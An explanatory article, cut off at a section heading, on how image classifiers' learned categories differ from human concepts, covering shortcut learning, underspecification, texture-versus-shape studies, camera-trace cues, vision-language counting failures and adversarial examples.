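# Do Learned Visual Categories Match Human Concepts? Models That Get the Typical Case Right and the Details Wrong

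## What it means for a learned category to match a human concept

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cow", "horse" or "truck". Programmers collect photographs that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels, so nobody has to write down what a cow looks like. Classifiers built this way do very well on ordinary photographs, but they may not have learned what people mean by "cow", because many different rules give the same answers on ordinary photographs and different answers on unusual ones. How the learned rules differ from human concepts is studied in computer vision, psychology and AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend.

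### How a classifier learns "cow"

Training starts with a set of labelled images. The training distribution is the mix of kinds of images these examples come from, including how common each kind is. If nine in ten cow pictures show a black-and-white animal on grass in daylight, that is the typical cow picture in the training distribution.

An image is stored as a grid of numbers recording the colour and brightness at each point. The model transforms these through many layers of arithmetic into a new list of numbers, called the representation. It then computes a score for each class, usually as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, with separate weights for each class. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If class c has score z_c, its probability is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. The model's answer is the class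 with the highest probability.

The loss measures how badly the model's answer fits the label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. For a picture labelled "cow", the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1. Training changes the model's weights in small steps to lower the total loss over all the examples. The formula contains nothing specific to cows, so information about the concept comes only from the images and their labels.

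After training, researchers test the model on held-out images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) explain in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that this test assumes the new images come from the same distribution as the training images. Test accuracy therefore measures little besides agreement on typical images. If one cow picture in 500 shows a cow on a beach, a model that gets only those pictures wrong scores 99.8% on cows, or 100% if the test set happens to contain no beach cows.

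The way researchers gather images has the same effect. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark, has 1,000 categories and a validation set of 50,000 images that in practice serves as its test set. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), its makers searched the internet for pictures of a given class, then asked people whether that class was present. Such a search mostly returns pictures that someone already thought worth labeling with the category's name. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest model in its comparison scores 91.3% on the original labels, but this score measures performance on pictures of that kind.

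### Three kinds of match

Write h(x) for the answer people would give to an image x, and f(x) for the model's answer. (Whether there is always such a thing as "the answer people would give" is a real problem, and it comes up below.)

In the weakest kind of match, f(x) and h(x) are nearly always the same for images drawn at random from the training distribution. Test accuracy estimates how often they agree.

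A stronger kind of match is having the same extension, which is the set of things a concept applies to. A model's "cow" has the same extension as the human concept when f(x) equals h(x) on every possible image, including images of cows on beaches, cows seen from underneath, cows painted blue, and horses in cow costumes.

The strongest kind of match is having the same criterion, the property by which a person or a model decides whether the concept applies. If all cows and no other animals had muzzles of a certain shape, a classifier that uses only the shape of the muzzle could identify cows without error in photographs of healthy animals. Its criterion would still differ from the human one, because a person would continue to call the animal a cow after an accident changed the shape of its muzzle.

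The muzzle example also shows how closely extension and criterion are tied. Add photographs of injured cows to the range of possible images and the difference in criterion becomes a difference in answers. The wider the range, the less room there is for two criteria to differ without ever disagreeing. One might then wonder why anybody should care about criteria at all. The practical reason is that nobody can test every possible image, and a model's criterion is what fixes its answers on the untested ones. So "mismatch" is best kept for a difference between the model's criterion and the human one, whether or not it has caused an error yet. (A criterion that works on the training distribution and fails where the intended concept would still apply is known as a shortcut.)

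In people, too, the ability to use a word to refer to objects can be separate from other parts of knowing the word. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on conceptual agreement between speakers, draws this distinction and cites evidence that some brain pathologies damage one and leave the other intact.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues for optimism that models will sort things into everyday perceptual categories on the same basis as people. A weak system may sort dogs from non-dogs by confused features, but at the limit of capability there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than to use the features that people use. This seems right, but it applies only to a system trained to get every case right. If the training set has no pictures of cows on beaches, training doesn't penalize the model for getting them wrong.

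### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" to describe gaps between intention and result, but these terms fit classifiers awkwardly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced them for learned models that are themselves optimizers, meaning systems that search through possible outputs for ones that do well on some objective. Such a system involves two objectives, the loss that the designers chose and the one that the model follows internally. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described the outer alignment problem as aligning human goals with the loss function. The inner alignment problem is to align the model's internal objective with that loss.

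*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) gives a stricter definition. An objective function is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. Perfect training and infinite data here mean that the model has the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. A model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal visible in its behaviour would not lead it to do anything that people would judge bad or dangerous. Inner alignment applies only to models that run a search of their own, and it requires the best policy for the model's internal objective to be aligned with the training objective.

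Hubinger's scheme classifies the error on the beach cow as a failure of robustness, which means doing well on the training objective even outside the training distribution. The error is not an outer alignment failure on the 2020 definition, because a model with the best possible loss on every image it ever receives would also get the beach cow right, provided that the label for that image would be correct. It is not an inner alignment failure either, because an ordinary classifier performs a fixed calculation and has no internal objective to compare with the loss.

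The 2019 wording was looser. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, an essay critical of the division, quotes it as "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". From here on, "outer alignment" has that broader sense and means how well the training objective, including its labels and images, fits what the designers intended. Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether to include the images, but leaving them out is hard for classifiers because the loss formula alone doesn't specify any categories.

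The essay also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that one can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. The essay goes further, arguing that a loss function is a tool for shaping a model, and a tool needn't resemble what it makes. A training set with no beaches could still produce a model that recognizes cows on beaches, so a gap in the pictures doesn't prove a gap in the model, though it is a reason to test the model for one.

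For a classifier it's more useful to ask where the departure from the human concept got in. There are several places.

The label set can express the concept badly. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Volkov and colleagues note that its class "tiger cat" in practice contains striped tabby cats, oncillas (small wild cats) and tigers. A model that learns this class perfectly has learned a category that nobody means by "tiger cat". Beyer and colleagues found a case where models had learned which of several correct labels the labelling process tended to favour. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of them ImageNet classes. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time.

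The images can also leave out cases, such as cows on a beach, even when every label is correct. The learned function can also depart from both the labels and the images. For example, if the training set contains a few correctly labelled beach cows, the model can classify them correctly by relying on some peculiarity of each picture, without learning to recognize beach cows in general.

The phrase "right aim, wrong details" covers the last two cases. The designers picked the concept they meant, and the labels apply it properly to ordinary pictures, but the model's criterion is wrong about something the data left open or the training failed to fix. A class like "tiger cat" has a different problem, because the aim itself is wrong. A single wrong answer doesn't show which of these has happened, and the remedies differ, since adding more photographs of beaches would not fix "tiger cat".

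### Whose concept of a cow?

People don't always agree on how to label an image, although h(x) has so far stood for a single human answer. The most direct measurement of this disagreement comes from Peterson and colleagues, who used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. These are 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, including horse, deer and dog but not cow. About 2,570 online workers each labeled 200 images, choosing one of the ten categories for each. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, so each image has a distribution of human answers instead of a single label.

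For most images, people's answers are concentrated on one label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives each image an uncertainty score based on the distribution of these answers. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, which suggests that the original labels capture people's answers well in most cases. The paper also reports that more accurate classifiers make a larger share of their errors on images that people are uncertain about. Some of the answers counted as errors in a good classifier are therefore weak evidence that its categories differ from human concepts.

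Disagreement of this kind is largely about what a picture shows, so two people who label a blurry image differently may have exactly the same concept of a horse. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary. They note that with sharp pictures and non-overlapping categories, people err too rarely for a small number of responses to reveal much. The disagreement is still informative. When the researchers trained eight kinds of network on the distributions of human answers instead of single labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of much less familiar ones. These gains are modest, but they would be hard to explain if the disagreement were only noise.

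People also differ over the concepts themselves. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people and asked half of them about ten common animals, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, and the other half about politicians. Each participant answered 36 such questions twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing, but agreement between people averaged 50%. This measure is presumably stricter than plain agreement, because its reported range across words goes down to 33%, while random pairs from a large group must agree at least about half the time on a two-way question. The clustering analysis is stronger evidence, since it allows for people's inconsistency with themselves. It found between 5 and 13 distinct variants of each animal concept in the sample, and the chance that two random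 people shared a variant ranged from 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. Participants tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did.

Neither experiment asked people which animals are seals. The first asked about similarity and the second about features (people agree that seals are slippery and disagree on whether they are graceful). Two people can disagree on whether a seal is graceful and still sort a thousand photographs identically. Marti and colleagues found differences in what people associate with a concept, which may bear on their criteria, but did not test its extension. The older work they cite by the linguist William Labov is more relevant to extension. Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places. He also found that they agree more about typical vessels than atypical ones, and typical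 cases are where classifiers do best too.

Researchers have tried to settle such boundaries for a thousand categories by re-labelling ImageNet. The original annotators only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, and Beyer and colleagues point out that a label can look fine until one sees the alternatives (a "passenger car" turns out to be a school bus). *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead had annotators select all the relevant labels from a list of candidates for 10,000 images. Beyer and colleagues did something similar for the whole validation set. Where the original label and a recent model's prediction conflicted, the new human judgments on average favoured the model.

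Volkov and colleagues then started again with trained annotators and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. An earlier survey, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), reports an estimate of about 20%. The new annotation also found that a third of the images contain objects from several classes and that 3.8% contain no object from any of the thousand classes. Four previous efforts had put the share of images with several classes between 11% and 21.6%. Much of that spread comes from how thoroughly the annotators searched each image, which is why Volkov's team dropped its first rule, to label every visible object.

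Plain mistakes account for a good part of the disagreement over labels. When annotators looked again at difficult images where they and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had disagreed, they accepted the model's answer in about half the cases. But some questions stayed open because the word's meaning didn't determine the answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. The team kept the label in these cases and attached a tag, "rendition" for toys and drawings and "reflection" for mirrors. This was a decision about how to use a word, so another team could have decided differently about a toy gun or a plastic cow without making an error.

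One of their corrections involved an image labelled "Saharan horned viper" that showed a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from it. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The image has a correct label, but most people couldn't determine it from the picture. For such categories, h(x) can't just be the label an ordinary person would give x.

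### When "mismatch" has a definite meaning

A mismatch is well defined on images for which nearly everyone who looks carefully and knows the relevant facts gives the same answer. For example, if a classifier labels a clear photograph of a cow on a beach as a boat, we can tell that it is wrong without a theory of concepts.

When people disagree about what an image shows, there is no single correct answer, but a model's probabilities can still be compared with the distribution of human answers. Peterson and colleagues use cross-entropy, which multiplies the share of people who chose each class by the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that class, then sums the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60 people in 100 call a blurred animal a cow and 40 call it a horse. A model that gives cow a probability of 0.6 and horse 0.4 scores 0.67, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01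 scores 1.85. Ordinary accuracy rates the two models equally because "cow" is the top answer for both. Cross-entropy makes sense here if people disagree because the picture is blurred. But if they disagree because they use a word in two different ways, a model that matches the average may not match how any one person uses it.

Other cases have no human standard to depart from. These include the line between "laptop" and "notebook", and images unlike anything people have had to name, such as a shape halfway between a cow and a cloud, which no labelling guideline covers. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* makes this point more generally about reward processes, which can be so inapplicable to a novel situation that it's unclear what optimising them would mean. Human labelling is one such process.

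The criteria people or models use to categorise things are harder to identify than the answers they give. As Marti and colleagues say, there is no complete account of how people represent concepts, so researchers have to infer human criteria from behaviour, much as they do with models. A claim that a model uses the wrong criterion for "cow" is well supported when it predicts a wrong answer on an image that people agree about. If the predicted difference appears only on cases such as plastic cows, where people disagree, the model may differ from any given person no more than another person does.

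## How different rules can fit the same pictures

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand, and for the camels it's the other way round. A classifier that ignores the animals and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 95% of the photographs right, and it would score about the same on new photographs from the same source. If the backgrounds were picked at random, it would score 50%. If 95% of the cows stood on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it would score 5%.

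A rule based on the animal's shape should work in all three cases. But shape is hard to make out when an animal is far away or half hidden, so suppose this rule is right 94% of the time in each. Anyone who wants to find cows would choose it. But training minimizes the loss only on the first set of photographs, where the shape rule is slightly worse. If a rule is right with probability p and assigns exactly that probability to its answers, its average loss is −(p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)), which is 0.199 for the grass rule and 0.227 for the shape rule.

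A real network can use both cues. If the two go wrong independently, the best way to combine them is to multiply their odds, which are 19 to 1 for the background and about 15.7 to 1 for the shape. When both cues point to "cow", the combined probability of a cow is 99.7%. When they disagree, the animal suggested by the background is slightly more likely, by 55% to 45%. Using both cues lowers the average loss to 0.092, so training will lead a network to learn shape as well. But even after learning a good deal about the shape of cows, the network gives the same top answer as the grass rule on every picture. It still labels every cow on sand a camel, and its scores remain 95%, 50% and 5%.

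A network could rely on grass even if a shape rule fit every picture perfectly, because grass is easier to learn. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this tendency, known as simplicity bias: when several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on simple ones, such as a background texture or a watermark, and neglect more complex ones. The 50 unusual photographs may not prevent this, because they are few enough for a network to memorise as exceptions.

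### Shortcuts, overfitting and label errors

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind, so low held-out accuracy reveals it. A shortcut works on both sets and fails only on images of a different kind.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category, so it had learned the position rule. Nothing in the training pictures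 favoured shape over the other two rules. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

Label errors, such as those in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, are a separate problem. The grass rule does well even though all 1,000 labels in the cow and camel set are correct.

Underspecification is a property of the whole set-up that produces a learned rule, including the architecture, the images, the loss and the training procedure, whereas overfitting and shortcuts are faults of a particular rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a set-up as underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. If the models whose expected loss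 on images from the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable behave differently on other images, nothing in the usual procedure selects the ones that people would want.

One example from outside vision has only two unknowns. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this rate, which is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. More early counts would not distinguish these two epidemics, but in the standard model the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

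D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the rule that scores best on the training distribution is the wrong one. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. Because ink predicts the label, every well-trained model should pick it up. The cow and camel set is a mild case of structural failure, because the grass rule beats the shape rule by a point. If 10% of the animals stood on the unusual background instead of 5%, the grass rule would score 90%, shape would score higher, and the combined classifier would follow shape whenever the two cues disagreed. If the two rules tied, the outcome could depend on chance.

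### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 50 times on ImageNet to see how much chance affects the results. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. All 50 networks scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

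D'Amour and colleagues then gave the networks stress tests, which use images chosen or made to separate the intended concept from a suspected shortcut. One set contained the same validation images with heavy pixelation, blur or altered contrast. Accuracy on the pixelated images averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on the clean images. Small differences in accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on damaged ones. Another set, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The networks' accuracies on it stayed close together, at around 26%, but two networks gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

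The same pattern appeared in larger models. The researchers took a bigger network already trained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it in 30 separate runs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 86.2%, with the same tiny spread between runs, while the spread on altered-contrast images was 1.9 points. In a medical test, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

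These are results from 2020, and they support a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from them. On pixelated images the networks lost about 56 points on average and differed from one another by only a few. Underspecification explains the differences. The shared loss must come from something the networks had in common, such as their architecture or training images, or from the damage to the pictures. The experiment also doesn't identify the criterion that any of the 50 networks used. (The researchers call their method conservative, because changing the seed reaches only some of the models that the set-up could have produced.)

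### Texture against shape

The most influential claim about which criterion networks use comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018; conference version 2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, where "CNN" means convolutional neural network. They tested whether networks classify images by shape or by texture. Using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, they made 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The images covered 16 everyday categories, and the researchers used only source pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly.

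People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers excluded answers that matched neither cue and calculated the share of the rest that matched the shape. This share was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. The researchers excluded many answers, and a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, so the percentages describe only the images where the answer matched one of the cues.

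To test whether the networks could have learned shape, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the label. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on these images, and its share of shape answers was 81%. So this architecture can learn either preference, and the training images largely determine which one it learns.

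A further test shows why a network can do well on ordinary ImageNet with a rule based on detail. Networks that could combine evidence only from patches 9 pixels wide, far too small to take in most objects, still had the right label among their top five answers for 70% of ImageNet pictures. On the repainted pictures, such networks did so for only 10%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, however, the shape-preferring network's top answer was right only 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the normal ResNet-50. Some of this gap arose because the shape-preferring network had never trained on an ordinary photograph. But texture also carries information about what an object is, so a rule that ignores it should be expected to lose some accuracy.

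Later models answered much more like people on this test. ViT-22B, a Google model from 2023 with 22 billion parameters, gave 87% shape answers. It is hard to say whether its size caused this, since it also differed from ResNet-50 in architecture, training procedure and amount of data. Hermann and colleagues had earlier traced the texture preference mainly to the training objective and to how researchers crop, blur and recolour images during training.

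*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original conclusion itself. It raises three objections to the method. The "texture" in the repainted images also carried colour and pieces of local shape. It covered the background as well as the object, so it had more area than the shape. And the icons that people clicked to respond were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

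The first objection depends partly on how texture and shape are defined. Geirhos and colleagues defined a texture as a region with uniform statistics, so a picture packed with bottles counts as "bottle texture" even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of small parts as local shape. A network that recognises a bottle's neck could therefore be classed as texture-based under the first definition and shape-based under the second.

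In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each scored on the unaltered pictures.

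| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

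The 27.6% is hard to reconcile with the idea that ResNet-50 recognises objects by texture alone. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that used only texture should have performed much better. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

I don't think the comparison between columns can carry the whole of that conclusion, though.

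Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape signal, so shuffling should lower accuracy more. They acknowledge that shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. In addition, some modern training methods cut up or mask images in ways that resemble the shuffle test. It is safer to compare people with networks on the same test, and this comparison supports part of the older claim. When texture was smoothed away, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%.

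The two designs also measure different things. A conflict test shows which cue a classifier follows when cues disagree, while a removal test shows whether the remaining cues are enough. When the animal and background conflict, the cow and camel classifier that combines both cues classifies every picture by its background. Yet its accuracy only falls from 95% to 94% when the background is blanked out, and stays at 95% when the animal is blanked out. Both results are correct, but the conflict test makes the classifier look wholly dependent on background, while the removal test makes it look dependent on neither cue in particular.

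Training changes convolutional networks' preference for texture so much that calling them texture-biased by nature is too strong. Both experiments are good evidence that older convolutional networks rely on small-scale detail more than people do. A result from Burgert and colleagues also suggests that the training images matter. Among models with the same ResNet-50 architecture, those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images depended more on texture.

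### Traces of the camera

Unlike grass and fur, some cues in an image are too faint for a viewer to notice. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines such cues, including the patterns that JPEG compression, resizing or a particular make of camera leaves in the pixels. It studies vision encoders, the models or parts of models that turn an image into a representation. A simple classifier given only this representation can tell how an image was compressed, or what kind of camera took it, with accuracy well above chance.

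The proposed explanation is that these traces help to predict the label. Among captioned images from the web, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test this, the researchers created a link between compression settings and ImageNet classes. They defined 22 settings, assigned one at random to each class, and recompressed the training images so that a chosen share of each class had its assigned setting. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the training set.

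When compression was not linked to class, the compression setting was barely detectable in the representation. It became easier to detect as the link grew stronger. Accuracy eventually fell on the original validation images but rose on validation images with the same link. The networks were using compression to predict the class, just as the grass rule uses grass. They also encoded more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes, so they seem to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

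This is good evidence for the mechanism, but less is known about how much it matters in practice. The natural association between compression and class in ImageNet is 0.047, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The artificial associations ranged from about 0.1 to 1, and the weak ones caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. For captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues compared three training sets in which the association between camera settings and topic was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera differences interfered most with recognition in the model trained on the set with the strongest association.

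Changing colours, blurring images and removing colour during training made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to the camera traces and raised its accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. These changes also disturb visible texture and colour, so the lower sensitivity to camera traces may explain only part of the gain.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, so a tester can ask it about a detail directly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested such models on altered versions of familiar things. Five models correctly counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals 2.12% of the time on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of these counts right and scored about 10% on altered flags.

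According to the paper, the models mostly answered from memory. Almost every dog in a photograph has four legs, so answering "four" because the animal is a dog gives the same result as counting its legs in nearly all ordinary pictures. The models could also have failed to see the extra leg. They did slightly worse on birds, which have thin legs. This suggests that visibility plays some part, although the scores were so close to zero that there was little room for a difference.

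Newer models do much better on this benchmark as a whole, but still make many mistakes. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) tested several models on 128 questions from the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 50.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 74.7%. Neither Haiku nor Luna is its maker's strongest model. The questions also cover altered objects other than animals, so these scores aren't directly comparable to the 2.12% for legs.

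Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen, and their results help to distinguish failing to see a detail from failing to use it. Giving the model a finer view of each image raised its score from 74.7% to 78.4%. Adding the effect of a step-by-step counting procedure to the model's weights raised the score further, to 91.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing how the model arrived at its answer, which suggests that it could often already see the altered detail but had answered by some other rule. The researchers developed the procedure with other questions from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may be specific to this kind of puzzle. Ordinary fine-tuning on those questions brought the score only to about 76%, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain.

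## Pairs of images that only the person, or only the model, can tell apart

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog has missed a change that any person would notice. Models also make the opposite mistake and change their answer when a person can see no relevant difference. Both mistakes involve pairs of images, which are informative because they isolate what a model's criterion depends on. If two pictures of a cow differ only in a faint speckle and a classifier labels one a horse, its criterion for "cow" must depend on the speckle.

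Let f(x) again be the model's answer to an image x, and h(x) the answer people would give. An adversarial example is an altered image x′ = x + δ, where δ is a list of small changes to the pixel values, for which h(x′) = h(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x). It shows that the model's criterion includes something people don't use. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) contrasts this with an "invariance-based" adversarial example, for which h(x′) ≠ h(x) but f(x′) = f(x). In that case, the model's criterion leaves out something people require. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports both faults in the same networks.

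The size of a change to a picture is usually measured by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 such values, and if each runs from 0 to 1, two pictures can be at most 388 apart. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130. A change with an L2 distance of 3, spread evenly across all the values, moves each by less than 0.01, or about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

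Researchers find such changes with the same kind of calculation used to train the network. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and researchers can calculate the same thing for each pixel. Small changes to many pixels, each in the direction that increases the loss, can add up to a different answer.

Researchers rarely check the condition h(x′) = h(x) by asking people about every altered image. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, explicitly assume that a small change does not alter an image's true class. This assumption is false for some changes that meet the usual definition of small.

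### Patterns that predict the label but that people miss

Adversarial examples, images altered to fool one network, often fool others too, sometimes into the same wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on this research, points out that this is hard to explain by overfitting. Overfitting would give a network odd quirks wherever it had no training data, but separately trained networks are unlikely to share the same quirks.

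Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the networks have instead learned real patterns. Imagine that 10,000 of the values in every cow picture are on average 0.01 brighter than usual, and that the same values are 0.01 darker in every horse picture. If each value also varies by about 0.2 from picture to picture, independently of the others, nobody could see the difference. But the average over all 10,000 values varies by only 0.002, so it separates cows from horses almost without error. Lowering each of these values by 0.02 makes a cow picture match the horse pattern. That change has length 2, and the picture still looks like a cow. (Real pixels aren't independent, so real patterns of this sort would be less reliable.)

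The formal definition covers two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature φ is any function that gives each image a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful if the average of y·φ(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. It is γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ after an adversary makes the allowed change to each image that lowers y·φ(x) the most. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ above zero but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. The brightness pattern is a useful, non-robust feature if the adversary may make changes of length 3.

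To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each training image, picked a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target, and gave it the target's label. A person would see a slightly noisy horse labelled "deer". In one version they chose the target at random for each image, and in the other they chose it according to the original class, so that every horse was labelled "deer", for example. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The second dataset in the table is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

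| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned from what people can see in those pictures would have learned to call horses "deer" and got nearly every test image wrong. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The networks must have learned a good deal from the faint alterations, and what they learned carried over to unaltered photographs. With random targets, some of the accuracy might instead come from visible features, which the alterations may have shifted slightly toward the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. With fixed targets, the visible features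 point to the wrong class, so they would have lowered accuracy.

The researchers also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until a network that resists small changes gave it nearly the same representation as the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to small changes. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's representation, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The training method was the same in both cases, so much of the vulnerability comes from the images.

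If networks pick up the same patterns from the data, that would explain why they fail on the same altered images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the seemingly mislabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a different network.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes these results to mean that the networks use real regularities that people can't recognise, perhaps because human eyesight isn't sharp enough. If so, more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same regularities. The results don't identify these regularities, but some could plausibly be the traces of compression and camera type that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

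The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that it does. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks. A new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary images either, so they look like plain defects of one network.

### Two spheres and a boundary that is wrong almost everywhere

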